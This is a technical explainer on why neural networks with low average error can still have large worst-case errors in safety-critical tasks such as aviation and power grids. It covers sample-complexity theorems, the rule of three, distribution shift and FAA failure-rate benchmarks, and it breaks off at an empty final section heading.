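# Limits of neural networks in modelling complex input-output relationships for safety-critical tasks

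## Average error and worst-case error

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. Engineers use neural networks where nobody can write down the exact relationship between inputs and outputs, or where the exact calculation is too slow. Some of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a single wrong output can kill people or black out an electricity grid. For example, networks can advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, check whether a power line will overload, and steer cars. The relationships in these tasks are usually complex, and networks that model complex relationships can be very accurate on average but badly wrong on particular inputs.

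### Networks, training and test sets

Call the true input-output relationship the *target function*, $f$. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, for instance sensor readings, and $f(x)$ is the correct output. A network takes the same list and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds further coefficients called biases, and (except for the last layer) applies a simple nonlinear operation to each result. In the notation of Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of the mathematics, a network with $L$ layers is

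$$\phi_\theta(x) = A_{L-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(A_1\,\rho(A_0x+b_0)+b_1)\cdots)+b_{L-1}$$

where the $A$'s hold the weights, the $b$'s hold the biases, $\theta$ stands for all of them together and $\rho$ is the nonlinear operation. In a *ReLU network* (for "rectified linear unit") that operation is $\rho(z)=\max(0,z)$. Since it consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear: flat facets that meet at creases, with no gaps between them.

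A neural network is trained on examples, each pairing an input with its correct output. The training algorithm measures the network's error on a small batch of examples, shifts every coefficient slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then run the network on a *held-out test set* of examples not used in training. If those examples come from the same source as the inputs in later use, the network's average error on them is a fair estimate of its average error in use. The largest error on the test set, the *test-set maximum*, can understate the largest error over all inputs but never overstate it.

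### Three norms and one example

The error at a single input is $|f(x)-\phi(x)|$. Mathematicians condense these errors into one number in several ways. With $P$ for the distribution of inputs and $X$ for the domain, the set of inputs under consideration, the common ones are

$$\|f-\phi\|_{L^1}=\int |f-\phi|\,dP,\qquad \|f-\phi\|_{L^2}=\Big(\int |f-\phi|^2\,dP\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|f-\phi\|_{L^\infty}=\max_{x\in X}|f(x)-\phi(x)|.$$

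The $L^1$ error is the plain average. The $L^2$ error squares before averaging, which gives large errors more weight, and takes the root at the end; its square is the mean squared error, the quantity that training usually minimises. The $L^\infty$ error is the *worst-case error*, also called the uniform error. (Strictly it ignores sets of inputs that have probability zero, a refinement that rarely matters for continuous functions.)

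The $L^1$ error never exceeds the $L^2$ error, and neither exceeds the worst-case error, but no general inequality holds in the reverse direction. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, starts from the fact that a small average error does not imply a small worst-case error, so a control engineer who needs a guarantee has to work on the maximum error directly. *Latent Inversion of Material Coefficients from Boundary Data via Finite Tests* (2026), which uses networks to infer a material's properties from measurements at its boundary, contains the same warning about mean squared errors in training and validation.

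Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, show the gap with a target that has only one input:

$$u(x)=\log(\sin(50x)+2)+\sin(5x).$$

The target function is a slow wave with a quick ripple on top. Over an interval of length 1 it ripples about eight times and stays between roughly −1 and 2.1. A ReLU network with 22 layers, 50 units wide (about 51,000 coefficients), was trained on 1,000 random samples for 5,000 passes and compared with the target at about 16.8 million points. The average error was 0.0028 and the worst-case error was 0.19, 68 times larger. These errors are about 0.1 per cent and 6 per cent of the target's range. The 0.19 is only the largest error at the tested points, but with one input and so many points, a much larger error elsewhere is unlikely.

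Too few samples is the obvious suspect, and it doesn't fit well. Each ripple contains more than a hundred samples. The slope of the target never exceeds about 34, so across a typical gap of 0.001 between neighbouring samples the target moves by at most 0.034. The network itself probably produced most of the error, and Berner and colleagues do point to this figure as a case of a well-trained network with a bump in it. Bumps are cheap for a ReLU network. Three units are enough:

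$$b(x)=\tfrac{1}{w}\big[\max(0,x-c+w)-2\max(0,x-c)+\max(0,x-c-w)\big]$$

equals 1 at $x=c$ and 0 everywhere further than $w$ from $c$. As $w$ shrinks the height stays at 1 and the area under the bump, which is what the average registers, shrinks to nothing.

Random testing can miss a large worst-case error. Suppose a network is exact except on one millionth of the inputs, where it is wrong by 1. Its $L^1$ error is one millionth, its $L^2$ error is one thousandth, and its worst-case error is 1. A test on 1,000 random inputs hits the bad region with probability $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about one in a thousand. Otherwise, the average and maximum errors on the test set are both zero. A system that evaluates the network a million times a day would encounter the error about once a day.

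A finite test can bound the error on every input if the error cannot change quickly. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If the error has Lipschitz constant $K$, and every input lies within distance $r$ of some tested point, then the worst-case error is at most the test-set maximum plus $Kr$. Bemporad uses this argument, bounding $K$ by the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the target and the network. Both $K$ and $r$ are hard to determine. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026), which needs similar constants for the gradient of a network, notes that they are rarely available in closed form, and that certifying the coverage of the samples becomes computationally demanding beyond a few dimensions. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for two inputs and $10^{20}$ for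 ten.

### What makes a relationship complex

Several properties of a target function widen the gap between average and worst-case error, and the number of inputs is probably the most important. For example, an error might peak at 1 and fall away with a slope of 10 along each axis. With one input, spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the peak is a triangle with a base of 0.2. It adds 0.1 to the average error, which any test would detect. With ten such inputs, the peak is a pyramid whose ten-dimensional base measures 0.2 on each side, and it adds only $0.2^{10}/11$, or about nine billionths. The network is no steeper than before, but the peak fills a much smaller share of the input space, so tests are far more likely to miss it.

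Abrupt changes in the correct output cause a different difficulty. For example, a protective relay trips at a certain current, and the right advice to a pilot changes from "climb" to "descend" at a certain geometry. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate such a jump with a ramp. Its error is therefore at least $J/2$ somewhere near a jump of size $J$, however large the network is. The average error can still go to zero if the ramp is in the right place, because training can make the ramp arbitrarily narrow. Fine detail, like the ripple in the one-input example, requires samples spaced more closely than the detail itself.

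Interactions between inputs can produce dangerous errors that barely affect the average. Suppose a plant has 20 switches and only one of their 1,048,576 combinations of settings is dangerous. If all combinations are equally likely, a network that misclassifies only that combination has an error rate of about one in a million, and studying the switches one at a time does not reveal the danger. Errors in rare operating conditions also have little effect on the average. A power grid that has just lost two lines at once obeys the same physics as on any other day, but its records contain hardly any such days, so the training data has the fewest examples where the network needs them most.

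### Where the error comes from

A wrong output can have three causes, which often occur together. Approximation error occurs when no setting of the coefficients reproduces the target. Statistical error occurs when some setting does, but the examples fit other settings just as well. Optimisation error occurs when the examples are sufficient but the training algorithm stops at a poor setting.

Jiao and colleagues give this division an exact form. Write $\mathcal{L}(\phi)$ for the average loss of a network over all inputs and $\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_n(\phi)$ for its average loss on the $n$ training examples. $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest average loss that any function could achieve; it is above zero only if the outputs contain noise. Then

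- $\mathcal{E}_{app}$ is the gap between $\mathcal{L}^*$ and the best average loss within the chosen class of networks,
- $\mathcal{E}_{sta}$ is the largest difference $|\mathcal{L}(\phi)-\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_n(\phi)|$ for any network in the class,
- $\mathcal{E}_{opt}$ is the gap between the training loss that the algorithm reached and the lowest training loss in the class.

Compare the trained network $\phi_A$ with any other network $\phi$ in the class. Its true loss exceeds its training loss by at most $\mathcal{E}_{sta}$. Its training loss exceeds that of $\phi$ by at most $\mathcal{E}_{opt}$. The training loss of $\phi$ exceeds the true loss of $\phi$ by at most $\mathcal{E}_{sta}$ again. Adding up, choosing the best $\phi$ and averaging over the random draw of the examples gives

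$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\phi_A)]-\mathcal{L}^*\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_{app}+2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_{sta}]+\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_{opt}].$$

The remedies conflict, because a larger network can represent more functions but, in the classical analysis, also needs more data to constrain it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes underfitting and overfitting as the two sides of this trade-off. Counting coefficients is only one way to measure the size of a class. Jiao and colleagues also review bounds that limit the magnitude of the weights, and these stay meaningful when a network has more coefficients than examples, as the network in the one-input example did.

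Every term in the inequality is an average over inputs. Someone could drive all three close to zero and still have the network that is wrong by 1 on a millionth of its inputs, since with squared loss its excess loss is only one millionth. The three origins do carry over to the worst-case error, where each is harder to control. A second experiment by Berner and colleagues shows the statistical one at work. They trained a network to imitate another network from 100 samples, and the worst-case error came out about eleven times the average error. This time the spikes were in the target, between the samples, where no training algorithm had any evidence of them. (They also prove that the number of samples needed to rule this out can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.)

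### Why safety engineers care about rare failures

Harm rarely grows in proportion to error. For example, one braking controller might always stop a car one centimetre past the line, while another stops exactly on the line except once in a million stops, when it overshoots by 100 metres. The second controller's average error is a tenth of a millimetre, a hundredth of the first's, but it is more dangerous because a 100-metre overshoot can kill people.

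For this reason, safety engineers weigh each kind of failure by its severity as well as its frequency. The result is also an average, in this case of harm, and lowering it can be a reason to deploy a system that sometimes fails. But this average is hard to estimate because it depends mostly on rare events.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, classifies failure conditions by their effects and sets a tolerable frequency for each class. "Major" conditions, which significantly reduce safety margins and may cause injuries, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. "Hazardous" conditions, which may kill a small number of people, should occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours. "Catastrophic" conditions, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should occur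 no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

British regulators derived the last figure during their work on the Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per ten million. They found it impractical to check that all possible catastrophic failures together stayed below that limit, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred of them and gave each an equal share, one per billion. The figure is rough but has a long record of use. The FAA cautions that it is not a goal for the accident rate and that meeting it is not enough where experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe.

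The figure of one in a billion flight hours applies to hazards that behave statistically, such as parts that wear out. An ordinary trained network gives the same wrong answer every time the same input recurs, so its error is more like a design mistake than a worn part. Chance affects which inputs the network receives. For design mistakes in complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical and points to disciplined development methods instead. The figure is therefore best read here as a benchmark for how rare a lethal error has to be.

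*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, records a concern that exaggerating worst cases could produce systems so cautious that they become less safe. An example is a car that brakes hard for every shadow.

### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose developers define a failure as an error above some threshold, run $n$ independent tests and see no failure. Let $p$ be the true probability of failure per test. The chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

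$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

According to the *rule of three*, if $n$ trials produce no failures, $3/n$ is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty runs of $n$ trials would be free of failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons whose colleagues were reporting operations with zero complications. They credit the formula to the statistician Hanley and give it for use with more than 30 cases.

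After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or about one failure in 3,300 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests are too few to show that. If one test stands for one flight hour, the limit is 300,000 times the rate that FAA guidance allows for a catastrophic failure. Lowering it to the FAA's rate of one in a billion would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight, though a fleet or a fast simulator would shorten the time proportionally. A network that produces an output every second would need a still lower failure rate per output, because it has 3,600 chances to fail each hour.

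The derivation assumes that the tests are independent. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one drive amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent tests. If the developers find failures, repair the network and run the same tests again, the repeated tests do not count as new ones. A smaller problem arises when such limits are added up over the parts of a system. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds, so the total is more cautious than the 5 per cent suggests.

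### Distribution shift

The remaining assumption, that inputs in actual use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, is usually the weakest. Both the rule of three and the average error depend on it. A difference between the two sets of inputs is called a *distribution shift*. If a network fails only in freezing fog, and freezing fog makes up a millionth of the test data, the failure rate on tests is at most one in a million. If the system is then moved to a valley where one hour in a hundred has freezing fog, the rate can rise ten-thousandfold, even though the network hasn't changed. *Science of Safe AI* lists brittleness under distribution shift among the weaknesses of statistical guarantees, which can also miss rare events and rest on assumptions about the inputs.

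A bound on the worst-case error does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on the input distribution. The error stays under the bound however often freezing fog occurs. Berner and colleagues give distribution shift as one reason for wanting uniform accuracy. But the bound holds only within its stated domain. Engineers therefore specify an *operational domain*, the set of conditions in which a system may work, and somebody has to notice when the system leaves it.

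Large errors can be difficult to notice. *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026) tested three *surrogates*, networks that imitate a slower exact calculation, here a finite element simulation. All three had low training error. Even the network with the smallest maximum errors on the test data had an error 15.6 times its mean error on the worst sample beyond the training data. Inputs outside the region spanned by the training inputs did not necessarily produce large errors. Errors were consistently large only when the solution lay beyond those in the training data, and an engineer cannot check for that in advance without running the slow calculation that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

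## Theory: what networks can represent and how much data learning takes

A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function with near-zero error at every input. Statistical error, which comes from learning from a limited number of examples, is much harder to remove. Theorems published since 2021 show that the number of examples needed to guarantee a small worst-case error can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, even when a network with a few hundred coefficients could reproduce the target function exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats representation and training as separate lines of research that only partly overlap.

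### The universal approximation theorem

In 1989 Cybenko and, independently, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved early versions of what mathematicians now call the *universal approximation theorem*. A common modern form concerns networks with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between the input and the output. Let $f$ be continuous on $[0,1]^d$, the set of inputs whose $d$ coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, and let $\rho$ be any continuous function that is not a polynomial, such as ReLU. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there are a number of units $N$ and coefficients $a_i$, $w_i$, $b_i$ such that

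$$\Big|f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\rho(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\Big|<\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }x\in[0,1]^d.$$

The inequality limits the worst-case error. The case of one input and ReLU units shows why it holds. A network with 1,000 units can divide the interval into 1,000 equal pieces and join the target's values at the division points with straight lines, because each unit adds one change of slope. If the slope of the target never exceeds $K$, the lines differ from the target by at most $K/2000$. The slope of the rippled target in the previous section stays below about 34, so the worst-case error is at most 0.017. The trained network had about 17 times as many coefficients as this one, and its worst-case error was 11 times larger.

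*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) calls these early results qualitative. The theorem puts no limit on $N$. It also does not cover data or training. The construction above used the exact value of the target at 1,000 chosen points and set every coefficient by hand.

### How large the network has to be

Later theorems supply the missing size. Suppose that the target has $s$ derivatives, none larger than 1, and cut the cube $[0,1]^d$ into $n$ equal boxes, each with sides of length $n^{-1/d}$. Inside a box, a Taylor polynomial (one that matches the target and its first $s-1$ derivatives at the centre) misses the target by an amount proportional to the side length to the power $s$. A deep network can imitate this patchwork of polynomials with a number of weights proportional to $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. The worst-case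 error of the best network with $n$ weights is therefore of order

$$n^{-s/d}.$$

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that no method with $n$ adjustable coefficients can improve on this exponent for the whole class of such targets if the coefficients vary continuously with the target. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 for targets with two derivatives takes 100 weights with two inputs and ten billion with ten. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

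Smoothness offsets the effect of more inputs. With ten inputs and ten derivatives, the exponent is 1 again and the count returns to 100, though the constants are larger. ReLU networks also need depth to benefit from smoothness, because their output is made of flat pieces. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) cites a result that, for a function with $d$ inputs and $s$ derivatives, a ReLU network needs at least about $s/(2d)$ layers to reach the exponent $s/d$. For two inputs and 20 derivatives, that is about five layers.

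The classical limits assume that coefficients vary continuously with the target. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how researchers got past these limits with bit encoding, which stores many pieces of information in the successive binary digits of a single weight for later layers to extract. This can as much as double the exponent. But these weights need very high precision, and a slight change in the target can make them change abruptly. Gradient training moves weights in small steps, so it probably doesn't find these solutions.

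*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* also criticises measuring a function's difficulty by how many derivatives it has. Bounds based on smoothness fail to predict which functions networks approximate easily. The paper proposes using the complexity of an algorithm that computes the function instead.

### Targets that need fewer weights

Several kinds of target escape the curse of dimensionality, at least as far as network size goes. Barron described one kind in 1993. Write the target as a sum of waves, let $\hat f(\omega)$ be the amplitude of the wave with frequency vector $\omega$, and define

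$$C_f=\int|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

If $C_f$ is finite, the target belongs to *Barron's class*, and a network with one hidden layer of $n$ sigmoid units (units whose output rises smoothly from one level to another) can achieve an $L^2$ error of at most $2rC_f/\sqrt n$ on a ball of radius $r$. The exponent of $n$ does not depend on the number of inputs. To prove the bound, one writes the target as an average over infinitely many units and draws $n$ of them at random. Their mean differs from the full average by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, just as a poll of $n$ voters has an error of that order. If $rC_f=1$, 40,000 units are enough for an error of 0.01, whether the network has three inputs or 300.

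The constant $C_f$ in Barron's bound can itself grow exponentially with $d$. The target function needs roughly $d/2$ derivatives to guarantee that $C_f$ is finite, so Barron's class requires smoother targets as the number of inputs rises. Barron's bound applies to the average error, but later authors proved versions for the worst-case error.

Compositional structure is more relevant to engineering. Suppose a function of eight inputs works like a knockout tournament: four two-input functions each combine a pair of inputs, two more combine those results in pairs, and a seventh combines the last two results. A network can approximate the seven functions separately and chain them together. If each function has two derivatives, the error in approximating it is inversely proportional to the number of weights, so an error of 0.01 takes about 100 weights per function and 700 in total. For a general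 function of eight inputs with two derivatives, the same accuracy takes about 100 million weights. Errors in the early functions pass through the later ones, and steep later functions enlarge them.

Depth helps with functions that oscillate. Telgarsky's example starts from a tent-shaped function that two ReLU units can form:

$$T(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max(0,x-\tfrac12).$$

Two ReLU units can compute the function $T$, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval from 0 to 1. Applying $T$ again to the output gives a graph with two teeth. Each further application doubles the number of teeth, so $k$ layers with two units each produce a sawtooth with $2^k$ straight pieces. With $k=20$, 40 units give 1,048,576 pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need more than a million units to produce as many, because each unit adds at most one crease. In 2016 Telgarsky proved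 more generally that for every $k$ there are networks with about $k^3$ layers of constant width that no network with about $k$ layers can approximate, even on average, unless it has on the order of $2^k$ units.

Each layer doubles the number of teeth in the sawtooth and also doubles its slope, which reaches $2^{20}$ after 20 layers. A small deep network can therefore represent an extremely steep function, and steepness determines how many samples a learner needs.

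### Bumps that fall between the samples

The main theorem of Berner and colleagues shows that learning a target function to within a small worst-case error requires an enormous number of queries, even under unusually favourable conditions. The target is itself a small ReLU network, so the approximation error is zero. The learning algorithm is given the number of layers, the width and a limit on the coefficients. It can query the target at any points and receives exact values, and its computing time is unlimited.

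Take the class of all ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, $L\ge3$ layers, at most $3d$ units per layer, and coefficients between $-c$ and $c$. If some algorithm reconstructs every function in this class with worst-case error at most $\varepsilon$ from $m$ samples, then

$$m\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{c^L(3d)^{L-2}}{512\,\varepsilon}\Big)^d .$$

The proof rests on a function that is zero everywhere except on a small bump around a point $y$:

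$$b(x)=h\cdot\max\Big(0,\;1-M\big(|x_1-y_1|+\cdots+|x_d-y_d|\big)\Big).$$

It has height $h$ at $y$ and vanishes wherever any coordinate differs from that of $y$ by more than $1/M$. A small network can form it. In the first layer, two units per input make a tent in that coordinate, and a third supplies a constant. The second layer adds the tents, subtracts the constants and cuts off everything below zero. Every unit in that layer computes the same bump, so the next layer can add up all $3d$ copies and multiply by $c$, and so can each layer after it. With all the coefficients at their limit, the height comes to

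$$h=\frac{\kappa}{M},\qquad \kappa=\tfrac12\,c^L(3d)^{L-2}.$$

The number $\kappa$ is the slope of the bump along each axis. It does not depend on $M$, so the network can represent a bump anywhere and make it arbitrarily narrow, as long as the height shrinks in proportion to the width.

The cube can be divided into $(M/2)^d$ cells with sides of length $2/M$, each with room for one bump. If $m < (M/2)^d$, at least one cell contains no sample. Let $b$ be the bump in that cell. The targets $b$ and $-b$ both equal zero at every sample, so the algorithm receives the same data for both and returns the same function. But the two targets are $2h$ apart at the centre of the cell, so this function is wrong there by at least $h$ for one of them.

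Choosing the sample points adaptively does not help. An adaptive algorithm picks each new point based on the values it has already received, but as long as every value is zero, it samples the same points it would if the target were zero everywhere. Berner and colleagues conclude that the bound also holds for active learning, in which the algorithm selects its own examples. Measuring derivatives does not help either, because they too are zero outside the bump. The bound therefore also covers physics-informed networks, which engineers train on how well the output satisfies a differential equation at sampled points.

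Choosing the sample points at random helps little. With smaller cells, any given set of samples misses at least half of the bumps, so an algorithm that samples at random still has a large expected error on some bumps.

### Three million samples for 136 coefficients

At an error of $\varepsilon=1/1024$ the bound simplifies to

$$m\;\ge\;2^d\,c^{dL}\,(3d)^{d(L-2)}.$$

A network with three inputs, three layers of 9, 9 and 1 units, and coefficients between −2 and 2 has $36+90+10=136$ coefficients. For this network, the bound gives $2^3\cdot2^9\cdot9^3=144^3$, or about 3 million samples. By comparison, 136 well-placed samples would determine a polynomial with 136 coefficients.

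The true requirement is higher, because the theorem also covers random algorithms and several other ways of measuring the error, which makes its constants loose. For this network, cells can be counted directly. The slope is $\kappa=36$, and setting $M=36{,}864$ gives bumps of height $1/1024$ and $18{,}432^3$ cells. A deterministic algorithm therefore needs about 6 trillion samples to guarantee an error below $1/1024$. Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound, about $8\times10^{18}$ samples in this case, by sampling the target on a regular grid and giving every input the value at its nearest grid point. The theorem's lower bound on $m$ and this upper bound grow in the same way as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and Berner and colleagues suspect that neither is quite optimal.

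For a larger example, they take 15 inputs, seven layers and the same limit of 2 on the coefficients. This network has 11,116 coefficients, which is tiny by current standards. They remark that the number of samples needed would exceed the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The formula gives about $10^{160}$ samples, roughly the square of that number.

These figures look less alarming given that the error of $1/1024$ is absolute and the functions in the class can be very large and very steep. The three-input network with every coefficient at 2 outputs 2,630 when all the inputs are 1. Relative to that output, an error of $1/1024$ is one part in 2.7 million. If the learner may be wrong by up to 1, the theorem's bound falls below a single sample, and the direct count gives $18^3=5{,}832$. In the 15-input class, bumps can have a slope of about 12 billion along each axis, which is steeper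 than most engineers would expect the response of a power line or an aircraft to be.

Restricting the weights more tightly has a large effect for the same reason. Suppose the squares of the weights in each layer can sum to at most 4, whereas before each weight could be as large as 2. The theorem's bound for the three-input case then drops from 3 million samples to 45, and the direct count drops from 6 trillion to about 12 million. Developers commonly penalize large weights during training, which tends to restrict them in this way but doesn't change the exponent $d$.

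In terms of slope, the direct count is simply

$$m\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{\kappa}{2\varepsilon}\Big)^d .$$

This would hold for any class of functions that contains all bumps of slope $\kappa$, whether or not the functions are networks. For instance, ruling out a bump of height 1 and slope 10 in a function of ten inputs takes at least $5^{10}$ (about 9.8 million) samples. Berner and colleagues show that knowing the target is a small network does not help, although one would expect it to because so few coefficients are unknown. Knowing that the target is a polynomial in one variable of degree less than $m$ does help. Such a polynomial is zero everywhere if it is zero at $m$ points, so it cannot have a bump that the samples miss, and $m$ samples determine it exactly. Berner and colleagues mention similar results for polynomials in many variables with few nonzero terms.

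### Average error needs far less data

For the $L^2$ error, the number of samples has to grow only polynomially with $d$. In the three-input example, a missed bump of height $1/1024$ adds about $7\times10^{-18}$ to the average error.

The positive result follows from counting the functions in the class. Two networks with almost equal weights compute almost equal functions, so only finitely many functions can be told apart at any given resolution. The number of samples needed to make training loss a reliable guide to average loss depends on the logarithm of this count, which grows in proportion to the number of weights and only logarithmically with the resolution. A related measure is the *pseudo-dimension* $D$, the largest number of inputs at which the class can produce every pattern of outputs above and below some set of thresholds. If the outputs stay within fixed limits, on the order of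 $D/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough for a mean squared error of $\epsilon$. For ReLU networks, $D$ is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, with a logarithmic factor. The 15-input network therefore has a pseudo-dimension of perhaps a million, whereas the worst case requires $10^{160}$ samples.

The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the network with the lowest training loss. This may take an infeasible amount of computing, though not for some restricted classes of networks. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) proves that for one such class, with normally distributed inputs, the numbers of samples and arithmetic operations grow only polynomially with the number of inputs and with $1/\varepsilon$. The theorem again measures error in $L^2$.

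### The rate per weight and the rate per sample

Grohs and Voigtlaender compare how fast the error can fall as network size grows with how fast it can fall as the number of samples grows. They consider the class of functions that ReLU networks approximate at a rate $\alpha$, meaning that for every $n$, some network with at most $n$ nonzero weights has a worst-case error of at most $n^{-\alpha}$. The corresponding rate for samples, $\beta_*$, is the largest exponent for which some algorithm guarantees an error of order $m^{-\beta_*}$ from $m$ samples of any function in the class. One would expect the two rates to be equal if about $n$ samples were enough to determine $n$ unknown weights. In earlier experiments, Adcock and Dexter found that trained networks fall short of the theoretical rates, and they named the shortfall the *theory-to-practice gap*.

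For the worst-case error, Grohs and Voigtlaender determined the rate per sample exactly. If the weights stay below a fixed size and the networks have at most $\ell$ layers, with $\ell\ge3$, it is

$$\beta_*=\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor},$$

where $\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor$ is $\ell/2$ rounded down. The rate is always below $1/d$, however large $\alpha$ is. If the number of layers may grow without limit, it is zero. Depth thus has opposite effects on the two rates: it reduces the weights needed to represent a function, and it raises the number of samples needed to identify one, because deeper networks can form steeper bumps.

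At a rate of $1/d$, halving the worst-case error takes $2^d$ times as much data. That is 8 times as much with three inputs and 1,024 times as much with ten. A developer with ten inputs and a million examples would need about a billion examples to halve the error, and about a trillion to halve it again.

The exact formula is usually worse than $1/d$. The following figures are for ten inputs, eight layers and a rate per weight of $\alpha=4$.

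| To halve the | the developer needs |
|---|---|
| worst-case error of the best possible network | 1.2 times the weights |
| guaranteed $L^2$ error from samples | 3.5 to 5.7 times the samples |
| guaranteed worst-case error from samples | about a million times the samples |

The middle row combines two results. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that some algorithm reaches an $L^2$ rate of at least $1/(2+2/\alpha)$, here 0.4, whatever the number of inputs. They also proved an upper limit, which Grohs and colleagues sharpened in 2025. For the $L^p$ error, which averages the $p$-th power of the error and takes the $p$-th root, the rate per sample is at most

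$$\frac1p+\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor}\;\le\;\frac1p+\frac1d .$$

For $p=2$ and ten inputs, the limit is at most 0.6, while the older bound allowed up to 1.5. As the number of inputs grows, the newer bound approaches one half, the rate at which the error of an opinion poll falls as its sample grows. Whether the limit can be lowered further is an open question. For the worst-case error, the term $1/p$ disappears and the limit is at most $1/d$.

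Their proof replaces the grid of bumps with a single bump at a random position. A cube around each of the $N$ sample points extends $\tfrac14N^{-1/d}$ in every direction. Together the cubes fill at most $2^{-d}$ of the input space, so a bump small enough to fit in one of them misses every sample with probability at least $1-2^{-d}$, which is more than 99.9 per cent for ten inputs. The bump's share of the space is of order $1/N$, which gives the term $1/p$, and the limit on its slope gives the rest.

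Grohs and colleagues then take up *operator learning*, where the input is a whole function rather than a list of numbers. For example, a network might receive the state of a fluid at every point and predict a later state. Such an input has infinitely many dimensions, so the term $1/d$ shrinks to zero. The best possible $L^p$ rate is then at most $1/p$. For the worst-case error over a compact, convex, infinite-dimensional set of inputs, no algebraic rate is possible, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee an error of order $N^{-\beta}$ for any positive $\beta$. The error may still fall, for instance like $1/\log N$, but a developer with 1,000 examples would then need a million to halve it. The result covers the Fourier neural operator and deep operator networks, two standard designs. Grohs and colleagues attribute the practical limits of operator learning to the information in the samples,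 since the networks themselves are expressive enough.

All these rates describe behaviour as the number of samples goes to infinity, and they leave out constants. Berner and colleagues point out that this behaviour often appears only at very high accuracy, so they wanted a bound with explicit numbers.

### Smooth targets and noisy data

Smooth targets are safer than the sharply creased bumps in these proofs, but an ordinary ReLU network does not fully benefit from the smoothness. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies targets with at least two derivatives, inputs spread evenly over the cube, and outputs with limited noise. The learner picks the ReLU network with the smallest squared error on the samples. The paper limits the networks' weights, outputs and slope to exclude those that merely fit the noise.

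Under these mild conditions, there are targets for which the expected worst-case error falls no faster than $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ with $n$ samples and $d$ inputs, however many derivatives the targets have. This holds for networks within a certain range of widths and depths. The $L^2$ error of the same networks can fall at the best rate any method can achieve, $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ for targets with $\alpha$ derivatives. With ten inputs and ten derivatives, halving the $L^2$ error takes 8 times as much data, while halving the worst-case error takes at least 2,048 times as much.

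Since the targets are smooth, the spikes in the error must come mainly from the network. An inequality of Gagliardo and Nirenberg explains why smoothness would prevent them. For a function $g$ with $\alpha$ derivatives,

$$\max|g|\;\le\;C\cdot S^{\,d/(2\alpha+d)}\cdot\|g\|_{L^2}^{\,2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

where $S$ measures the size of $g$ and its derivatives and $C$ is a constant. A function can only be tall and thin if its derivatives are large. Let $g$ be the error of a network with ten inputs, set $C$ and $S$ to 1, and suppose that the $L^2$ error is one millionth. If the error function has ten derivatives, its maximum is at most 0.0001. A ReLU network has creases, so one can only use $\alpha$ up to 1, and the maximum may then be as large as 0.1.

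Ding and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units such as SiLU and GELU, which resemble ReLU with the corner rounded off and are already common in large language models. They prove that networks of such units can exploit compositional structure in the target and so reduce the curse of dimensionality for the worst-case error. They also note that older methods such as splines and Fourier series typically avoid the problem. The remedy applies only to smooth targets, because the extra derivatives it requires do not exist where the correct output has corners or jumps, as with the protective relay.

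### How far these theorems reach

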